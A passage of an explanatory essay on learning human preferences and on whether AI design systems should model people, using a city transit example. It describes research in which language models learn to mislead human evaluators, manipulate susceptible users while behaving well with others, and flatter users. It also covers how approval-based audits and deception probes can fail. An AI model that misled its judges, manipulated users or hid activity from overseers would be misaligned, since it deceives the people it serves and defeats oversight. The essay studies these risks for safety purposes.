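Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann show this, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes p and R. In the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward function gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three explanations above. All three are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest pair. A sensible account of the residents needs much more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why it sways them more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong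 and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is more complex, but don't prove it. They do prove that reversing the signs of both p and R leaves the behaviour unchanged and the complexity about the same, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion by considering the easiest version of the problem he could, in which a computer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. He thinks that even then, nobody knows how to work out what the person wants. Engineers normally improve a model by making it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only imitates her, mistakes included. To design a better bus network than a human planner could, a system has to know which parts of the planner's behaviour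 to discard. Christiano therefore calls the model of human errors "the main affair". He expects simple error models to work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

### Assumptions that might be enough

People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share some assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because they define what counts as a reasonable want or a reasonable way of pursuing it. The practical problem is to find out how few of these assumptions a machine needs.

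*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This doesn't rule out a person who always does the opposite of what she wants, so the paper adds a further assumption, either that she comes fairly close to getting what she wants or that the researchers already know what she wants in some of the tasks. Planners could apply the latter by asking residents to find the quickest trip on a map. Because the planners know the goal, wrong answers show how residents misread maps, and the planners can allow for those mistakes when residents judge a new network.

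Shah and colleagues ran experiments on simulated people who moved around a small grid with biases such as short-sightedness. Learning how these people planned sometimes gave better estimates of what they wanted than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network only approximated their planning, and the resulting loss of accuracy was greater than the gain from learning. The researchers concluded that, for the foreseeable future, engineers would have to combine learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

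Other assumptions concern how consistently people choose. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), if an observer assumes only that people learn to do nearly as well as they could, their behaviour reveals their favourite action in each situation but does not, in general, reveal how they rank the others. An observer can estimate the whole ranking by assuming that people choose better options more often according to a fixed rule, such as the Bradley–Terry rule for pairs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments determines her reward function up to a constant. A change in fares might provide the second environment. But such a proof depends on knowing how she makes decisions, and more environments alone would not remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann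 found.

An observer can also change what happens. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options and updates her beliefs from results she may misperceive. Suppose a tram is on time on 80 percent of days, and a resident remembers half of the late days as on time. To her, the tram then seems on time 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 90 percent of the time. An unbiased resident whose tram really is on time 90 percent of the time would behave exactly the same way, so the biased resident's choices alone can never reveal her bias.

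This changes if her bias grows with her confidence, so that the surer she is that the tram is reliable, the more readily she explains away a delay. The observer can then detect the bias by arranging a run of failures that would make an unbiased user give up the tram but not a biased one. Biechy and colleagues calculate how long a run is enough. A city can't ethically make trams late to study its passengers, but it has records of how often its trams were late, whereas the observer in the model sees only choices. The city has no such records of how safe or comfortable the rides were.

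Perhaps the error model doesn't have to be exact. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first give a discouraging result, that a tiny difference between how people behave and how a system assumes they behave can make its estimate of what they want wildly wrong. But they had to construct this case by altering behaviour at exactly the points that the system observed. Under a smoother condition, they obtain a limit:

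average squared error in the inferred wants ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour

Roughly, the condition is that once an action becomes less attractive as a want grows, it doesn't become attractive again as the want grows further. The constant c measures how strongly that condition holds. Halving the error in the model of behaviour halves the limit. Simulations with several biases, and data from people playing a moon-landing game, were consistent with this more hopeful result. Engineers still can't determine the error from people's behaviour, because it depends on what those people really want.

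### Optimising a learned judge

Even a judge trained on unbiased ratings will misjudge designs if a search optimises hard enough for its scores. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold-standard score rose, levelled off and then fell.

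When the system simply generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the gold score followed a curve of this form:

true gain = d × (r − s × d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how hard the system searched, and r and s depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = r/(2s). Suppose a judge of bus networks has r = 1 and s = 0.25. Picking the highest-scoring of 10 networks gives a gain of 0.83. The gain reaches its peak of 1.00 with about 150 networks and falls to 0.95 with 1,000. If the curve kept its shape that far, the gain would fall to 0.38 with a million, so a city would do better to stop after about 150. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. However, a city can't tell where the peak is without a gold standard.

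Gao and colleagues' labels had no bias relative to their gold standard, so their experiment shows the effect of imperfect learning alone. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when the labels are biased. The researchers used questions that tempt people into known errors, each with a sound answer and a biased one, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model gave the sound answer 42.4 percent of the time before it was optimised against a reward model fitted to these ratings, and 1.8 percent of the time afterwards. Although a quarter of the ratings had favoured the sound answers, optimisation almost eliminated those answers, because the model gets the most reward by always giving the answer that most raters prefer.

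### The dummy in the driver's seat

A written objective has no raters to sway and no base model. Car safety is a good case for checking whether that keeps human bias out, because carmakers have designed to written crash tests for decades. A test specifies a speed, a barrier and limits on the forces that instruments record inside a dummy, so nobody's opinion of the car enters the score.

But people chose which body the crash-test dummy represents. The dummy regulators have relied on most, the Hybrid III, represents an average American man, about 175 centimetres tall and 78 kilograms. American airbag rules added a small female dummy in the early 2000s, but it is largely a scaled-down version of the male one, and at about 150 centimetres and 49 kilograms it represents only the smallest women. Women differ from men in more than size, for example in the shape of the pelvis and in how their necks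 respond to a crash.

Suppose one seat design injures 8 percent of men and 14 percent of women in a given crash, and another injures 9 percent of men and 10 percent of women. If half the occupants are women, the second seat is better, because it injures 9.5 percent of occupants and the first injures 11 percent. Someone who tested the seats with only a male dummy would choose the first. Repeating the test 100 times would make them more certain of the wrong choice, as extra raters did with the polished plan.

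The injury figures are consistent with such a bias but don't measure it. In 2019 Jason Forman and colleagues at the University of Virginia estimated that, among people wearing seat belts, women had 73 percent higher odds of serious injury in a frontal crash than men, after allowing for age, build, the severity of the crash and the age of the car. In 2021 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found that much of the overall gap came from differences in the cars men and women drive and the crashes they have, though women were still about twice as likely to suffer a moderate injury in comparable frontal crashes. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates that women's extra risk of dying in a similar crash fell from about 18 percent in models built before 2010 to about 6 percent in models from 2010 to 2020. Cars can therefore become safer for people the main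 test represents badly, and nobody has established how much of the remaining gap is due to the dummies.

The rules have been slow to change. In November 2025 the US Department of Transportation presented the design of a new female crash-test dummy, the THOR-05F, which engineers based on data about women's bodies. But no one has to test with it until it is added to the safety standards and the government's ratings, which still specified older dummies at the time of the announcement.

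A written objective can also be biased, because its author decides whom it describes. For example, a transit simulator is biased if it assumes that everybody walks to the stop at the pace of a healthy adult. This bias is easier to find than bias in a reward model. Anyone can look up the weight of a crash-test dummy and object to it, but it took a study of thousands of words to find that one reward model leans towards freedom and another towards love.

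### Wider panels, visible disagreement and corrections

A city that asked the wrong people can ask others or reweight the answers it has. In the phone-app example, residents over 60 were 20 percent of the raters but half the city, so each of their answers should count 2.5 times and each younger person's 0.625 times. With those weights, plan A again gets 52.5 percent. Reweighting works only if the older people who use the app think like those who don't. Recruiting a broader panel avoids that assumption. For the PRISM project, published in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected ratings of AI answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries and found that which language models ranked highest depended on whose ratings they counted. But a broader panel doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, so if polish impresses everybody, even a perfectly representative panel will choose plan B.

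Someone also has to decide how to handle the panel's disagreements. Most preference models pool them into one score. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that when raters differ in ways the data doesn't record, pooling amounts to a Borda count, so a design's rank can depend on which other designs the raters compared it with. They proposed fitting a spread of scores for each design instead of a single number. A council could then see that network C's good average combines high scores from commuters, who love it, with low scores from wheelchair users, who can't use it. The spread reveals a political dispute that a single score would hide, but the council still has to make the decision, and errors that all the raters share stay hidden.

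Shared errors need a correction, and some are easy to measure. The planners could have an artist draw plan B twice, once plainly and once with the shelters and trees, and show each version to half the residents. If the plain version averages 5.5 and the polished one 6.3, polish adds 0.8. This gets around the problem of subtraction by assuming that the style of a drawing has no bearing on how good the bus network is, a normative assumption few people would dispute. For an AI judge, shuffling the order of the options and averaging the verdicts deals with position bias in a similar way. If the city were choosing a tram shelter, however, its looks would be part of its value, and the drawing experiment wouldn't show how much of the 0.8 to remove.

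When engineers know the kinds of error but not their size, they can give suspect answers less weight. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate the probability D that bias explained each choice, then set the weight of that choice to

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − D)))

Here t is the level of suspicion at which a choice keeps half its weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 keeps 98 percent of its weight and one with D = 0.9 keeps 2 percent. The method helped a great deal on the simulated ratings:

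| Biased choices for every sound one | Sound answers after ordinary training | Sound answers after weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method worked only where the language model could recognise the bias. In tests on the same data, results improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the model detected more than 85 percent of the time, but by at most one point for the four it detected less than 55 percent of the time. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each kind to find where the detector pointed the wrong way, and reversed it for those kinds.

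That was possible because the questions had an answer key. One question describes a politically active woman called Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many people choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bus networks have no such answer key. If a detector treated residents' attachment to an old tram line as a bias towards the familiar, it might be correcting a mistake or overruling something they value. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people reason badly.

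A system can use knowledge of people's errors to exploit them as well as to correct for them. If it has learned that polish adds 0.8 to a rating, it can subtract 0.8, or it can add trees to the drawing to get a higher rating for the same design.

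## Whether to keep knowledge of people out of the designer

A system that adds trees to a drawing because councils like them must have learned that preference. Engineers could try to prevent this by building a designer that knows as little as possible about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues for trying, mainly because of what a city can conclude when a design looks good to the people who check it.

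### What approval is worth as evidence

Suppose a city tests an AI designer on invented cities, first ordinary ones and then strange ones, and each time it returns a sensible-looking transit network with measurements and arguments in its favour. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the city should now run it on the real streets and build what it proposes depends partly on whether the system models people. A bad network can look good only by accident if the system has no such model, but a system that has one may have found a network that suits the planners' judgement instead of the passengers' needs. The planners would struggle to notice, because they would be checking the network with the same judgement it was made to suit. The city therefore wants an independent audit, a check that nobody has optimised the system to pass.

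Bayes' rule shows how much is at stake. Say the designer produces 1,000 networks, of which 200 are good, and 90 percent of the good ones look good to the planners. That makes 180. If 10 percent of the 800 bad networks also look good, that adds 80, so a good-looking network is good with probability 180/260, or 0.69. Now suppose the designer knows what impresses planners, and 60 percent of its bad networks look good. That adds 480, and the probability falls to 180/660, or 0.27. In general,

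P(good, given that it looks good) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × q)

where q is the share of bad designs that look good. When q reaches 90 percent, bad networks look good as often as good ones do, and the planners' approval tells the city nothing.

The example holds the share of good designs at 20 percent, but a designer that understands people may produce better networks because it knows what passengers need. If 60 percent of its networks were good, an approved network would again have a 0.69 probability of being good, even with q at 60 percent. The audit argument therefore works only if knowledge of people helps the system make designs look good more than it helps make them good. Kumar and Garrabrant in effect accept this condition, since they expect the city to be fooled to the extent that a bad network that looks good is easier to design than a good one. A designer has little to gain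 from faking a bus shelter, because a decent one is easy to design. It has more to gain from faking a metro that has to work for a century, which is very hard to design but fairly easy to draw attractively.

Keeping people out of the designer doesn't make the audit fully independent either. When planners reject a network, engineers repair the faults that the planners noticed and run the system again. If each run were unrelated to the last, the first network to pass would still be good with probability 0.69, no matter how many had been rejected. But if the repairs double q to 20 percent without making more designs good, the probability drops to 0.53. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges, because a city rejects a handful of designs while a search can test every candidate against its model.

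A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the city tries the network out with real buses and counts passengers, and this trial passes 90 percent of good networks and 10 percent of bad ones, regardless of what the planners thought of them. A network that passes both checks then has a 0.77 probability of being good, even if the designer has raised q to 60 percent. If the second check were instead another committee misled by the same drawings, the probability would stay at 0.27.

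### Models trained on approval

To measure q, an experimenter needs tasks with known right answers and judges who don't know them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the model was right.

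The table shows how often people approved wrong answers. The last column uses those figures as q in the transit example, keeping the assumption that 20 percent of designs are good and 90 percent of those look good.

| Setting | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | Chance that an approved network is good, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 41.0% and 65.1% | 35% and 26% |
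| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% and 70.2% | 33% and 24% |
| Programs | 29.6% and 47.9% | 43% and 32% |

The students judging the programs spent slightly longer on the later ones and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. But the wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test the students thought of. One passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 27 percent of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on correctness itself, its wrong answers misled people far less.

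These results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training had cut off the stories so early that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were never given the stories, so they couldn't check whether an answer was correct. Since the language model couldn't learn to answer correctly either, training could only make its answers sound more convincing. In their own runs, about 98 percent of the trained model's answers were the same letter.

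Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used the general reward model, this time with full stories, a newer language model that could read them, and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, it learned little but still didn't exploit the reward model. They didn't rerun the study with human judges, so q after the repairs is unknown. They also didn't retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of its problem descriptions had been cut off too.

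The criticism fits Kumar and Garrabrant's condition rather well. In the faulty set-up, being right was nearly impossible but sounding right was easy, and the model learned to sound right. It became more accurate once the repaired set-up made being right feasible. A transit designer would have the same problem as the model in the faulty set-up if it received no data on where people travel, or if its judges couldn't check what matters, such as whether a tunnel will stay dry in 2090.

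Even without the bugs, the experiment would have tested something slightly different from the audit argument. The language models had learned from human text, so they knew plenty about people both before and after the training, which changed the behaviour it rewarded. In the programming task, the reward came from a written rule rather than a model of people. The rule checked whether a program passed the two simplest tests, which the researchers chose because students mostly wrote simple tests. The results are therefore more about optimising for a judge's approval than about knowing how the judge thinks. A direct test would compare two designers that produce equally good networks, one trained with data about people and one without, and count how many of their bad networks the same planners approve.

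There is better evidence that optimising for users' approval can go wrong. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to pick out and manipulate the susceptible users, even when these were only 2 percent of the total, and to behave well with the rest. An auditor who sampled 20 conversations at random would have had about a two-thirds chance of seeing no vulnerable user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered real users excessively. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the new version was slightly off, but users in trials, who were the same kind of people whose ratings had shaped it, seemed to like it, so the company released it.

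### Mistakes that make use of what the system knows

Programming errors are another reason for caution about giving a designer knowledge of people. Engineers rarely build exactly the system they intended, so systems close to the intended one need to be safe too. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a mistake changes how a system uses its knowledge, and that the worst outcomes are more likely if that knowledge is about what people value. Their toy example is a system whose objective has the wrong sign.

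OpenAI had already made this mistake in 2019, while training a language model to write text that human raters liked. The training was supposed to maximise

r − β × (distance from ordinary text)

where r is the predicted human rating and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model's writing normal. Someone reorganised the code and accidentally reversed the sign of r. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty as well, so the model kept writing fluent English while it looked for the lowest ratings it could get. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished.

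The instructions to the raters thus became instructions for producing the worst possible output. If a bug reversed the sign in a program that models only trip times, the program would send buses in circles. If it reversed the sign in a detailed model of what residents value, it could produce a network that misses the hospital, wakes the most people at night and runs through the cemetery. Any planner would reject either network as absurd, though, so a reversed sign is mainly a danger in a system that acts before anybody checks its design.

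A more practical danger is that a system starts to hide its activity or manipulate its users. A good psychological model would help it predict which loopholes they will overlook. Outsiders, too, could exploit a system's knowledge of people. If a system knows and cares how much residents value step-free stops, somebody who wants the tram to pass his land could threaten to sabotage the lifts unless the system changes the route. He would have nothing to threaten the system with if it only minimised driving time.

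Kumar and Garrabrant also mention two worries that are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer. And because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling makes this only slightly more likely.

A designer that knows nothing about people can still harm them by accident, however. For example, a bug in a program that knows only about soil and concrete can flood a tunnel full of passengers. The argument from bugs is about the very worst outcomes, so it doesn't show that a designer without knowledge of people would do less damage on average.

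### Watching for any thought about people

By 2021 Garrabrant had come to rely more on a different reason. He told Shah that he had always felt modelling people was "close" to manipulating them, and that he now saw this closeness as a problem for whoever supervises the system. Suppose engineers can partly read what a system is computing. If the system should be thinking only about physics, any thought about people is a warning sign. If its job requires thinking about people, the engineers must tell honest thoughts about them from manipulative ones, and these can be almost the same. For example, an AI that designs transit systems might predict that a councillor will misread a chart of waiting times. It would make the same prediction whether it planned to redraw the chart more clearly or exploit her mistake.

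Garrabrant thought that engineers might learn to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people after 20 years of hard work, but he had no hope that they could make the finer distinction in very capable systems. Shah agreed that the finer distinction is harder to make but was much more optimistic. Engineers can look for internal signals associated with deception, set traps during training, and examine what the system would have done in other circumstances.

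Wen and colleagues tried one such method, a probe, which is a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The probe could detect faulty programs from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on the models Wen and colleagues had trained. This supports Garrabrant's pessimism only a little, because a model may write a faulty program without representing that it is faulty, in which case there is no dishonesty for the probe to detect.

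The coarser test works poorly when the task involves people. Passengers are part of the transit problem, so an alarm for thoughts about people would sound constantly. The alarm would make more sense for the program that designs the brakes. Garrabrant also said he had no exact definition of what the alarm should detect. He suggested something like mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another, but thought nobody had yet invented the right concept.

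### Three ways to arrange the knowledge

If knowledge of people is both useful and risky, engineers have to decide whether to include it in a design system and, if so, where. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a proposal called STEM AI, which would leave it out. Drexler would put it in separate models that help to check designs. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed giving a system as much of it as possible but no goals to use it for. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how LawZero, which Bengio founded, is trying to build such a system.

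| Arrangement | What the designer knows | Who judges the designs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM AI | Science, engineering and mathematics | People, or tests they write | Tasks that involve people, and systems capable enough to find out about people themselves |
| Drexler's services | The task and its specification, while a separate model predicts approval | The approval model raises concerns and people decide | A search that optimises against the approval model, and customers who prefer flattering advice |
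| Scientist AI | Everything it can learn, including how people behave | A neutral estimator gives probabilities, and people say which outcomes they want | Forecasts that change what they forecast, and users who add a goal from outside |

### A designer that studies only science

Engineers would train a STEM AI only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals to make sure it doesn't reason about anything else. Hubinger hoped this would make it much less able to trick people. He also pointed out that it might be very useful, since advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than most other things an AI could do.

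A STEM AI could design the transit system's tunnels, brakes and signals. It could also choose routes if people first turned the choice into a mathematical problem with no people in it, as Holliday partly did in Laval. The planners would judge the results, and their approval would be fairly good evidence that the designs were good, because the AI had never modelled planners.

Hubinger didn't think leaving people out would be enough. He expected the best possible STEM AI to have goals that conflict with people's, so its safety would depend on keeping it from pursuing those goals. A system that considers only its own problems might also build another system that considers more than that. Making other AI systems safe requires thinking about people, so a STEM AI can't help with that work and could speed up technology without making the next system any safer.

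Shah thought a STEM AI would be the safer choice while such systems were only somewhat more capable than people, because a system that doesn't understand people would struggle to carry out a plan against them. He was much more worried about scaling it up. A far more capable system with goals of its own would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the world outside its problems, including people, and it might learn about them very quickly. Its makers would then have a system that understood people but hadn't been trained in what they want. Garrabrant accepted that nobody should rely on the approach forever, but he saw it as a way to get some valuable technology first, perhaps including tools for making later systems safe.

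Such a system also poses a safety risk if it has to discover its own ways of reasoning, because these may be harder to understand than ones copied from people. Garrabrant didn't claim to know whether this risk is larger than the risk from human models, but he argued that researchers should study both because they are so different. Shah judged that training AI with human help was over a hundred times more likely to work as an overall plan.

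### A separate model of approval

In Drexler's arrangement, the design system can contain a lot of knowledge about people outside the generator, the component that searches for designs. Another component talks to the client and turns vague wishes into a specification. The generator works from that specification, and its designs go through screening and comparison with rival designs before anyone builds them. Models trained to predict human approval are used to propose goals for the system, and models of disapproval are used to propose constraints, such as limits on side effects that people might regard as important.

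Drexler doesn't expect these models to be accurate enough to replace people. He argues that an imperfect model should be better at predicting whether people will be concerned about something than whether they will approve of it. A program may be unable to predict whether residents would accept closing a street for a tram line, but it can easily predict that they will have opinions, and it should then consult them. This modest use of a human model fits the evidence on AI judges of sketches and posters, which were more useful for rough sorting than for picking a winner.

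He also explains how to remove one incentive to manipulate the client. Suppose plan A would bring the city 10 units of benefit and the council has a 50 percent chance of accepting it. Plan B would bring only 8 units but looks better in pictures, so its chance is 90 percent. If engineers train an adviser to maximise the benefit its advice produces, A scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 and B scores 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The adviser recommends B, and it can raise its score further by making the council more likely to accept. If they train it to maximise the benefit a plan would bring if the council accepted it, A scores 10 and B scores 8. The adviser then recommends A and gains nothing from making the plan more appealing, for example by adding trees to the drawing.

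That works as long as the benefit doesn't depend on approval. If the 10 units are a preference model's prediction of how much people will like the plan, flattering drawings raise the prediction and the incentive returns. How often the system consults the approval model also matters. Using predicted approval to choose the best of ten finished networks applies about 3.3 bits of selection, while using it to choose one from a million applies about 20. Choosing from a million gives the search far more chances to find networks that the model overrates, as happened in the experiments on over-optimised reward models. It also makes the approval model useless as an independent audit.

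Drexler himself names competition as a weakness. If developers succeed by selling the advice that clients like best, the most seductive systems will win even though honest ones are available. For example, a consultancy may lose business if its software rates councils' favourite tram lines as mistakes and a competitor's software never does.

### A predictor with no goals

Fornasiere and colleagues reject the idea that ignorance makes a system safe. They break agency into three parts: intelligence, the actions available to a system, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They want a highly intelligent system with few available actions and as little goal-directedness as possible. It would predict how people behave the same way it predicts how planets move.

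Ordinary human text is poor training data for this because people write to persuade as well as to inform. LawZero therefore plans to rewrite the training data so that claims come with their sources. For example, "The new tram will cut traffic" would become "The tram company claimed in a brochure that the new tram will cut traffic." The rewritten statement is true even if the company's claim is false, and the system has to work out from all the evidence whether the claim is right. Training on a thousand copies of the brochure would teach the system more about the company but wouldn't make it more confident that the tram will cut traffic.

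The system has two parts, a generator and an estimator. The generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, some of which may be misleading. The estimator then assigns probabilities, and the generator's output takes effect only if the estimator approves it. Only the estimator has to be neutral. To keep it neutral, training would give it feedback only on whether its predictions were accurate, never on whether they led to good or bad results in the world.

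However, aiming for accuracy can bring preferences back in when a forecast affects the outcome. Suppose the estimator publishes a 90 percent chance that a new tram line will be busy. Developers then build flats beside the line, and it is busy nine times out of ten. If the estimator had published 20 percent, they would have stayed away, and the line would have been busy only two times in ten. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy doesn't settle which one to publish, and a system that chooses between them is shaping the city. LawZero's remedy is to ask only conditional questions during training, of the form "if you answered 90 percent, how likely would a busy line be?" A rule that ignores the consequences then picks among the consistent answers, for instance by preferring the least committal one about the future. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is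 an open problem, and they are still building and testing the components.

A city could use the estimator to find out how likely each network is to raise fares, cause accidents or empty a shopping street, but it would still have to say how much it cares about each outcome. It might also want to ask which network residents would choose if they had full information. But one of the two restrictions proposed for a public version bars questions about how people or other agents would behave, because the answers could help someone do harm. An ordinary council could then not ask what residents would choose, which is the question for which a human model is most useful.

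A system can also have goals even if its predictor has none. Suppose engineers with full access use a search program to rank a million networks by the estimated probability that the council will vote yes. Neither the estimator nor the search program has a goal, but together they optimise for approval using the best available knowledge of the people who give it. The audit argument would then apply in full. A neutral predictor helps only if people also choose carefully which of its predictions to optimise.

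### Taking people out of the training data

STEM AI requires engineers to keep knowledge of people out of a model, and recent experiments suggest that this works surprisingly well for some other subjects. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text about biology that might help someone build a weapon. The filtering did not hurt the models' performance on unrelated subjects. It also held up against later attempts to teach them the missing material, through up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. In January 2026 Neil Rathi and Alec Radford reported that, for removing medical knowledge, filtering individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than filtering whole documents, and became more effective as models grew. Their largest filtered model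 was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

Both experiments removed a technical subject that most writing never mentions. Knowledge of people is much harder to separate, because people wrote the text and appear in most of it. Even a table of steel strengths contains a safety margin that somebody chose. A filter strict enough to remove the psychology of councillors would probably remove most other text too. The leading models are good at design partly because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so a company that gave up most of it would be at a disadvantage against competitors that kept it.

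Removing every visible mention of people might not be enough either. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues had a language model that preferred owls write lists of numbers, removed anything suspicious from the lists, and trained a second model on them. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The effect appeared when both models were copies of the same original, but generally not when they came from different ones, so it is less of a threat to a STEM AI trained from scratch. But engineers who retrained an existing language model on physics problems written by a copy of itself could pass on traits that no reader of the problems would find.

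O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use the dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt. This gap matters more for a transit designer, because a city that trained one only on engineering would still have to tell it where people live, when they travel and how far they will walk. If the planners also explained why they had rejected its last three networks, the designer would begin to learn about its judges.

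Withholding information about the audit itself may be more realistic. A designer can know how passengers behave without knowing who sits on the review committee, what the committee has approved before or which tests it will run. These facts take up far less text than knowledge of people in general, so engineers could remove them much more easily. A system that had learned from human writing would still guess that planners like handsome drawings, so q would stay higher than if the system knew nothing about people. But if secrecy about the audit lowered q from 60 percent to 30, the probability that an approved network is good would rise from 0.27 to 0.43.
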